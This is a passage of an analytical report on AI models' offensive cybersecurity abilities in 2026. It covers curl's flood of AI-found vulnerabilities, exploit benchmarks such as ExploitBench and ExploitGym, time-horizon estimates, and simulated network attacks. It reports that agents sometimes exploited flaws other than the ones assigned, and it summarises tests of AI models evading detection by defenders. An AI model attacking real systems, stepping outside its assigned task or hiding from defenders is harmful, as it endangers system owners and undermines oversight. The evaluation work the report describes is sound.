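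OSS Scanner's next batch was less impressive. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five of its 45 supposed vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Only four described no real problem. The acceptance rate was lower partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, but Stenberg also thought the scanner applied that label far too readily. Epoch AI had credited Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Anthropic doesn't name the model behind OSS Scanner, but at curl the company's tools have been much better at avoiding false alarms than at judging severity.

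By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its bounty had produced in six years. According to Stenberg, a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them. Most of the rest must have been logic errors or something similar. AI-assisted searching had therefore spread well beyond the memory errors that are easiest to verify automatically. At curl, however, a small, tired team still did the final verification, and in July it stopped accepting reports for a month to recover.

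Nearly all of these vulnerabilities were of low or medium severity. Many of the newer reports describe strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. curl has an almost unlimited number of such combinations, and a machine can keep trying them, so the number of vulnerabilities can grow much faster than the danger to users.

Stenberg has also suggested that if searchers were running out of old flaws, the median age of new finds would drop sharply, because more of them would be recent mistakes. That hadn't happened by late June.

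He has not seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability. The tools find more instances of familiar mistakes, as the search claim predicts.

### Firefox, Linux and Anthropic's partners

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had received Anthropic's reports of 112 flaws, was more enthusiastic. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not uncovered any entirely new classes of vulnerability.

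A model could match an elite researcher through insight or by reading far more code, and Mozilla's judgement fits both. The absence of new vulnerability classes is only weak evidence against insight, because human experts hardly ever discover a new class either, and because finding the OpenBSD flaw took insight even though it consisted of familiar mistakes.

Other companies in Epoch AI's survey described results that fit one explanation more clearly. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. That is at least 17 times the usual pace, but it measures volume. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit, which takes more than reading many files. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said the model was better than earlier ones and had helped strengthen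 some of AWS's best-tested systems. Of these statements, AWS's comes closest to evidence of greater insight. However, all these companies received free use of the model, and AWS also sells access to it.

Linux maintainers have said less about this. In April 2026, Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects were also getting more and better reports. People from the Linux kernel, Firefox and about 25 other projects said they were. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed no change had little reason to answer. But the list includes databases, media libraries, web servers and programming languages, so the increase wasn't limited to curl.

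Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, commented on AISLE's success at curl in August. He wrote that he was seeing the same thing in Linux and had "no idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow". If he was right, how a company used its models visibly affected the results.

### The count at 21 organisations

Epoch AI tried to measure the increase across many organisations by counting the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable participants in Project Glasswing. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

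The count leaves out minor flaws, so the odd combinations of options that inflate curl's total shouldn't affect it much. The count is good evidence that these organisations were finding and publishing many more serious flaws than before, in a wide range of products. Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep growing, because organisations often publish flaws some time after finding them.

The count ends in May, but curl's later releases give some idea of what happened next in one project. curl published 18 vulnerabilities in June, 10 in early September and, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), 22 in mid-October. These releases covered periods of eight, ten and six weeks, so the weekly rate fell from about 2.3 to 1 and then rose to 3.7.

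The dip in September came partly from the July pause. Stenberg wondered in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* whether a month's worth of delayed reports would arrive as soon as curl reopened. Only seven came in the first week, and one of them was a confirmed vulnerability. Then AISLE ran its system on curl again, and the queue filled up. So the number of flaws curl published in a given month depended heavily on who was looking for them.

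### More ability or more spending

The timing of the rise at the 21 organisations suggests that Mythos Preview caused it. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which started with eleven partners besides Anthropic and more than 40 other organisations, also offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. The model and the funding became available at the same time, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally large search.

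At the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 such searches. The results would depend on which code the participants searched. In code that nobody had searched with AI before, spending three or four times as much might turn up three or four times as many flaws, even with the same model. The same increase would turn up far fewer in code searched as thoroughly as curl. The spending explanation is plausible because large companies own a great deal of code that had not been searched with AI.

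curl's experience also suggests that part of the rise would have happened without Mythos Preview. Its flood of good reports began in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model on April 7. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. Most outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so they must have been using other models. Since the 21 organisations in Epoch AI's count all had access, there is no comparison group to show how much their numbers would have risen anyway.

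Publicity and staff time also affect the count. A company that joins a well-known security programme probably assigns more engineers to check reports and publish fixes, and some of the flaws they publish may come from a backlog.

Separating these explanations would require giving an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. The closest test Epoch AI found is an internal Anthropic one in which models look for flaws in open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7 percent of attempts, compared with 61.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, at least one of two Opus 4.8 runs would succeed 85 percent of the time, more than making up the difference. In practice a second run would help less, because some programs are probably too hard for Opus 4.8 every time. The test results also don't cover the models available in 2025, the year of Epoch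 AI's baseline. Carlini could not reproduce most of his Linux results with older models, which suggests that the improvement since 2025 was much larger.

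## Controlled tests of exploit writing

Researchers can test exploit writing by giving several models the same known flaw and a similar budget, which makes it easier to separate a model's ability from the money spent on it. These tests are also the best evidence on the claim that writing exploits stayed harder for AI than finding flaws until 2026.

### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

In early 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws the model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. An exploit counted only if it could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 in total, and two succeeded. Anthropic estimated that finding flaws cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them.

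Carlini and colleagues then repeated the test with Mythos Preview. The model wrote 181 working exploits, and in another 29 attempts it gained control of a processor register, a partial success. These figures count successful attempts, so many of the exploits may use the same flaw. If the two tests were equally large, Opus 4.6 would have needed about ninety times as many attempts to write 181 exploits.

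At $2,000 per working exploit, repeated attempts with Opus 4.6 might still have been worthwhile. But both successes may have come from the easiest flaws, in which case further attempts on the other flaws would have been wasted.

The target imitated the Firefox process that handles a web page, but lacked the sandbox and other defences that normally surround it. Neither model therefore broke into a complete browser, and a real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox. The missing defences make both results look more dangerous than they were, but don't affect the comparison between the models.

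### From crashes to takeovers

The test on about 7,000 entry points measured finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in the same runs. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash a model caused from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached grade 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached grades 3 and 4 a handful of times and took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

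Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, so the models differed much more in exploitation than in discovery. If Opus 4.6 had turned crashes into takeovers at the same rate as Mythos Preview, its roughly 250 crashes would have led to about four takeovers. The chance of getting none would have been about 1.5 percent, assuming that the two models' crashes were equally easy to exploit.

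Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on N-days, which are vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed. They gave it a list of 100 memory errors in the Linux kernel, disclosed in 2024 and 2025, and it selected 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those 40 produced a program that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of these exploits combined several flaws, took less than a day to write and cost under $2,000. The human specialists in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to write an exploit.

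In a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting the same flaw, so memory may have helped. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for unpublished flaws. The two exploits they describe in detail also need a permission that ordinary users don't have on most well-protected machines.

Attacking Linux from another machine proved much harder. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defence. Those layers were less effective against an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. The model gained full control this way in nearly a dozen cases, by chaining two, three or four flaws. For example,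 one flaw might reveal where something was in memory, and another might let the attacker change it. An attacker on the network usually has fewer ways to find out where things are in memory.

Mythos Preview also wrote exploits for every major browser, including one that used four flaws and escaped the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched. They say they worked with the model to make some of these exploits more severe, so the browser exploits that chain the most flaws are weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

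### Easier targets

Models from late 2025 could already write exploits for a small enough program. Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and had them attack QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and they produced more than 40 exploits. The Opus 4.5 agent had found the flaw they exploited, so there was no published exploit to copy. Heelan set six tasks with different defences, restrictions and goals, such as writing a file or connecting to an outside server. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

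Heelan ran each agent ten times, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 for Opus 4.5. That was enough for every task except the hardest, and most took less than an hour. The hardest task required GPT-5.2 to write a file with six protections active and without QuickJS's own file functions, which Heelan had removed. It succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens, by linking seven function calls. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150.

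QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan considers it at least ten times less complex. He therefore didn't treat his results as proof that the same models could exploit a browser. The Firefox test supports his caution, because Opus 4.6, a newer model than Opus 4.5, almost always failed it.

Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, are another area where exploitation lagged less. An attacker who finds a flaw in a contract may be able to take the money directly, without working out how a program arranges its memory. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on twelve contracts that real attackers had exploited too recently for the models to have learned about the attacks in training. The models had to both find and exploit each flaw.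 With eight tries per contract, Mythos Preview exploited all twelve and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

The exploitation claim is therefore too broad if it covers all software. It is more accurate for large, well-defended programs, where exploiting a crash takes much more work than finding it.

### How far models got with V8

Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, is one of those programs. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 past V8 flaws. It gave the models a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. V8's standard defences were on, including a sandbox that confines a web page's data to one region of memory.

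Lee and Brumley measured 16 steps towards a complete exploit, rather than only success or failure. The model must reach the faulty code, show that the flaw is real, gain control of memory inside the sandbox, get beyond the sandbox, and then run code of the attacker's choosing. A program checks each step. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The table shows for how many of the 41 flaws a model reached each stage in its best run.

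| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access beyond it | Ran attacker's code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

The best public models could trigger more than half of the flaws but almost never escaped the sandbox. A test that counted crashes as successes would have made them look fairly close to Mythos Preview.

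Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lacked reasoning ability and that a larger budget would not have helped much. The models' failed runs ended at many different points, whereas most would have ended at turn 300 if the models had run out of turns. Lee and Brumley also write that each step took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before. This argument is weaker, because the number of turns would also rise steeply if budget were the problem, and the measured rise was much smaller. On average, Mythos Preview needed 139 turns to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to get beyond it.

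The cost figures support their conclusion better. Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $25,000. It typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit, so about 36 runs succeeded, at about $700 each. At that price, the $6,300 spent on GPT-5.5's runs should have produced about nine working exploits, and the $3,600 spent on Opus 4.7's about five. Neither model produced any, so the higher spending on Mythos Preview doesn't explain its lead.

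The software around a model made a smaller difference. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit with Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and cost only $10 per run. Reminders to keep working or wrap up raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini's from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview completed 16 exploits with reminders and 18 without. Across both versions of the test, it exploited 21 different flaws, according to Cheng and colleagues.

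Bugcrowd, where Brumley also works, concluded that public models were "not replacements for elite exploit developers" but could speed up the work of skilled researchers.

Because the V8 flaws are public, a model might have memorised an exploit. Lee and Brumley changed the memory layout between rounds of grading, which defeated 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address. Changing the layout prevents simple copying but not the recall of a general method. Based on the transcripts, they thought models were recalling techniques, as a human expert would, and working out how to apply them.

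### Nearly 900 flaws and a time limit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received a description and an input that triggered it. The agent had one attempt of up to two hours to retrieve a secret that it could reach only by running unauthorised code. Standard defences were off in the main test.

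Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Some failures were unavoidable, because not every flaw allows an attacker to run code. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent do, which would mean that Mythos Preview exploited about 27 percent of the exploitable flaws.

Some models failed partly because they stopped early. Opus 4.7, though newer than Opus 4.6, succeeded on only 7 flaws and spent an average of 14 minutes on each. It often classified a flaw as useless to an attacker and stopped. More persistence might have improved its score.

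When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, however, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours. This suggests that a model must be good enough to make use of additional computation, though Opus 4.6 might still have gained from many fresh attempts, which could take different paths.

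Agents also often retrieved the secret through a flaw other than the one assigned. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times, and Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. Usually the agent had noticed a more powerful flaw nearby. In a few cases it decided that the assigned flaw was hopeless and searched for another. Some of the flaws they used instead may have been known ones in old software, but the pattern fits the exploitation claim, because these agents sometimes found it easier to find a second flaw than to exploit the first.

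Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences turned on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. Every other model's total fell to zero. The defences still stopped most of the exploits, but the two best models' results show that they were no longer a complete barrier.

The comparison is slightly less even because Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Cheng and colleagues, however, describe all the models' prompts as identical. One file is unlikely to account for the difference between 15 successes and 157.

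### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's cyber index, which includes these two benchmarks, compares each model with the trend since early 2025. It puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the index gives only a rough idea of how far apart the two models were.

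The jump was large, but at the earlier pace of progress, an equally capable model would have arrived seven months later, around November 2026.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had thought the two models were about equal. Several tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Many older benchmarks had also become too easy to distinguish the two models. Much of the measured jump therefore comes from a few harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The index also includes capture-the-flag tasks, simulated networks and one test of defensive work, so it doesn't measure only exploit writing.

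### Models since Mythos Preview

By September 2026, newer models had passed Mythos Preview. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

Mythos Preview had 157 successes on ExploitGym, or 17.5 percent, with a two-hour limit, whereas OpenAI ran its own models without a time limit. Fable's score is for a version with fewer safeguards.

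OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built the test in the last column because models might have learned about the older V8 flaws in training. Scores on the new flaws were much lower. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent, partly because of the 300-turn limit, but it reached only 11.5 percent when fewer runs hit a limit. Memorisation may explain some of the drop. The new test was also harder because the exploits had to work in official releases of Chrome and some of the flaws may not be exploitable.

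GPT-6 Astra's score of 39 percent is therefore more informative than its perfect score on the older set. During this test, it found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. In separate assessments led by experts, it built a chain that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user administrator privileges. OpenAI describes both targets as hardened but doesn't name them.

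*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware without planted flaws, where a task may require finding a new flaw or exploiting a known one. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy tasks, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 to 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at all three levels. Neither model solved any task in the highest category, "Elite".

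### What closed the gap

Better models account for most of the change, since the Firefox test gave earlier and later models the same flaws, and the crash test gave each model one run per entry point. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. They attribute its ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

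More computation helped models that were already capable. Heelan could solve harder QuickJS tasks by using more tokens, until his budget ran out, and Mythos Preview kept making progress after two hours on ExploitGym. Opus 4.6 did not, even with triple the time. This is consistent with Heelan's condition that an agent must be able to make a sensible next attempt after a failure.

Most of the techniques were old. Carlini and colleagues call exploit writing "a mostly mechanical process" of joining well-understood parts, and point out that most human experts also reuse known methods. Heelan's agents similarly exploited known gaps in the defences, and only the combinations were new. On this view, models caught up when they could reliably carry out many familiar steps in a row.

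The work was harder than the word "mechanical" suggests. In the V8 tests, models that knew many of the same techniques still couldn't escape the sandbox. They evidently lacked the ability to choose which techniques to combine and adapt them to a particular flaw.

One V8 exploit also bears on the objection by one of Ptacek's colleagues that models may be unable to use unpublished techniques. The known exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that had no public description to copy. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the writer of an earlier exploit, and they had "quickly dismissed" it as too complex.

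This is good evidence that a model can reach an unpublished technique, though it is a single case. It doesn't show that a model can come up with ideas beyond human experts, because two experts had already thought of this technique. The difficulty of carrying it out put them off, and that difficulty is less of an obstacle for a model that can work through hundreds of steps.

Lee and Brumley report other cases in which experienced exploit writers expected a flaw to yield much less than Mythos Preview got from it. These experts knew the subject as well as anyone, so their mistake lends some support to the yardstick claim. They may have been judging what was practical for a person.

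## Timed tasks and simulated networks

The exploit writers who underestimated Mythos Preview may have been thinking of what a person could do in a reasonable time. If human effort is a poor guide to what models can do, the time people need for a security task should poorly predict whether a model will complete it. Several groups have timed people on such tasks and then given the same tasks to models. Others have built simulated networks to test whether a model that can carry out the separate steps of an attack can also complete a long series of them.

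### Forty puzzles and the fastest human teams

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) contains 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four recent competitions. They include breaking encryption, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. For each task, the model receives a description, some files and often a server to attack.

The researchers measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. The times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Solving times are more objective than the points many competitions use, which organisers choose before anybody has tried the task. However, the times describe the fastest team, not a typical expert, and they depend on who entered.

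In 2024, Zhang, Perry and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each of 40 tasks. The models solved 73 percent of the tasks that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven tasks.

A few extra attempts made little difference. With three attempts per task, GPT-4o went from five solved tasks to seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at seven. Neither solved a task that took human teams longer than 11 minutes. Zhang, Perry and colleagues thought models struggled with the "insights" that take experts time to figure out. No model solved the hardest task, even with a hint about the right technique.

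But the test also made long tasks difficult for reasons unrelated to insight. Each model could take only 15 actions and see only its original instructions and its last three actions. A person working under those rules would also have trouble with a two-hour puzzle. When the researchers split the tasks into smaller questions and allowed three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished a task that had taken the fastest team just over two hours. The questions both shortened the steps and gave away part of the solution, so it isn't clear which helped.

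Claude Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete every Cybench task, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the head of an AI industry body. Epoch AI also considers the benchmark essentially saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. Because such a model fails none of the tasks, Cybench can't show whether human solving time still predicts what it can do.

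### From solving times to time horizons

With enough timed tasks, researchers can summarise a model's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time an expert needs. One way to write it is

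P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50 percent horizon. When t = h, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success.

The exponent β describes how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon. If β is 4, it completes 6 percent of them, which is closer to the sharp limit in the 2024 Cybench results. If β is 0, it has a 50 percent chance at every task length, so the time a human needs for a task doesn't help predict whether the model will complete it.

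The exponent is therefore the figure most directly relevant to whether a task's difficulty for humans is a misleading guide to a model's success. Headlines about time horizons usually give only h and how quickly it doubles, but a model can have a long horizon even if human time predicts its successes and failures only loosely.

Horizons at different success rates also aren't comparable. Setting P to 80 percent gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a model that completes half of three-hour tasks would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 45 minutes.

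### The AI Security Institute's 80 percent horizon

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses the stricter threshold. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains AISI's method. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest, and those estimates could be too high or too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes.

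In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, its estimate had been eight months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend had implied.

Nobody knows how much better these models are, because AISI ran out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on any of them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

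AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so its results understate what models can do. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task every time. AISI keeps the limit because the newest models succeed so often without it that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

The token limit helps in judging the search claim because it separates the effect of better models from that of more spending, which the count of vulnerabilities at Anthropic's partners could not do. Under a fixed limit, a longer horizon can't come from using more tokens, so most of the growth must come from models achieving more with the same number. This is good evidence that the models improved quickly, at least on tasks of this kind.

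### Three hours, or ten with more tokens

Sean Peters, a researcher who had recently moved into AI safety, made an earlier estimate in June 2025. His note, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cybersecurity benchmarks, with human completion times ranging from half a second to 25 hours. It found that the best models had a 50 percent horizon of 6 minutes, which was doubling about every five months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) acknowledges clear limitations, including that each model had only one attempt per task.

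The work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and to a larger study with ten professional security practitioners, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, had 50 percent horizons of just over three hours when limited to two million tokens. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

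An increase from six minutes to three hours is nearly five doublings. At five months per doubling, the increase should have taken about two years, but only about eight months separated the two sets of models. Much of the increase must therefore come from differences between the studies.

One likely difference is whose time counts as human time. The fastest competition team solved the easiest Cybench task in 2 minutes, whereas *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, lists Cybench tasks as taking 37 minutes to 6.3 hours. Lyptus may have used only some of the tasks, but a skilled professional working alone probably also needs much longer than the fastest of many teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports the same problem in a live contest, where the models' time horizon changed with the share of top human teams that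 counted as experts.

A model's measured time horizon depends on which human experts' times it is compared with. Elite hackers finish tasks faster than ordinary professionals, so using their times can give a much shorter horizon, even when the model's results are identical.

Lyptus also tested the effect of persistence by rerunning the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens. The model's 50 percent horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, though it had gained no new skill.

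Some of this gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger limit, because Lyptus reran only the failures and kept the successes. If each attempt at a task has a 29 percent chance of success, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds about half the time. With a β of 1, a second independent attempt alone would lengthen a horizon of 3.1 hours to about 7.5 hours. The second attempt probably contributed less than this, since real attempts aren't independent and a model that fails once because it lacks a skill will probably fail again. But extra attempts and extra computation together made a large difference.

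This is some of the clearest support for the search claim, though it comes from a 2026 model. It contrasts with the ExploitGym result, where tripling the time limit hardly helped Opus 4.6, perhaps because most of Lyptus's tasks were puzzles or separate pieces of work that somebody had already solved.

### Does human difficulty mislead?

In 2024, the time humans needed for a Cybench task was very strongly linked to whether models could solve it, which counts against the view that difficulty for humans is a misleading guide to difficulty for models. A forecaster who expected models to solve the quick tasks and fail the slow ones would have been right about almost every task. Expecting the limit to stay near 11 minutes would have been a mistake about the speed of progress, and an exaggerated respect for elite hackers isn't needed to explain it.

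Other evidence suggests a looser link. AISI calls human time an inexact predictor, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. On Irregular's test with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, though the labels are predictions of difficulty and some may be wrong. Difficulty still mattered at the highest level, where Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

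The time a task takes people seems to predict its difficulty for AI better within one kind of work than between kinds. People usually took longer to discover vulnerabilities than to exploit them, so a forecaster who ranked the two jobs by human time would have expected AI to learn exploitation first. AI learned discovery first, as a forecaster would have expected from the higher prestige of exploit writers.

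This counts against the yardstick claim. Forecasters could reasonably use elite status to judge which job would take AI longer, and solving time to judge which puzzles would, but they couldn't use either to predict when models would catch up.

### A network attack in 32 steps

A task can take a person a long time because it needs one difficult idea or because it needs many ordinary steps. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test the ability to find the difficult idea. Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's tests, lists reasons for building them: capture-the-flag tasks have limited complexity, lack realism and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

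In The Last Ones, AISI's first well-known range, the agent starts with a foothold in a company's network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as grouped into nine milestones. The agent has to break into several machines, collect passwords and figure out how an unfamiliar program works. It can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on AISI's shorter tasks. When its working memory fills up, it continues from a summary.

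Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that a human professional needs about 20 hours for the whole simulated attack. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer version, which became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Full completions of The Last Ones | Full completions of Cooling Tower |
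|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, moderately higher than Opus 4.6's, includes three runs out of ten that completed all 32 steps. The other seven must therefore have averaged about 18, not far beyond Opus 4.6's average. This suggests that certain steps around the middle stopped both models, and that Mythos Preview usually finished the attack if it got past them, though it is hard to be sure from only ten runs.

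The newer version of Mythos Preview may have been only slightly more reliable at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising completions from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 would require raising the success rate per step from about 96 percent to 98 percent.

More tokens helped here as well, and AISI found that recent models gained the most from a larger budget, as in the exploit tests. It expected results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

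By July 2026, two of the best models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over the range's simulated company, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

However, The Last Ones has weak security and no defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could exploit systems "with weak security posture". The range therefore tests whether a model can sustain a long attack, but not whether it can avoid the irreversible mistakes Heelan worried about on live networks.

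### Scenarios that earlier models could not finish

The testing lab Irregular has a similar benchmark, CyScenarioBench, with ten long scenarios in which the model must plan an attack, adapt to unexpected events and recover from failed steps. Only a complete attack counts as a success.

Its early results are the most direct evidence that the length of tasks limited models. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex reports that the model did well on separate problems, particularly in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but couldn't carry out a full operation. Irregular attributes the failures to "limited reliability in sequencing and adapting" techniques rather than to missing techniques. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex describes the same pattern. That model also completed no scenario, although Lyptus found it could do half of the separate tasks that take an expert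 three hours.

Later models did much better. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores published by different companies are comparable.

| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and its success rate on full scenarios was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's. Irregular also gave the two models 22 short tasks, which alone would have understated the difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 percent of the time on short network attacks and 85 percent of the time on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on both.

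GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 51 percent of the tests of evasion, which means avoiding detection or getting past defensive tools, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 percent. By September 2026 long attacks had become much easier for models, but hiding from defenders apparently had not. At these success rates, an attack that has to avoid detection several times would usually fail.

### Zero Energy

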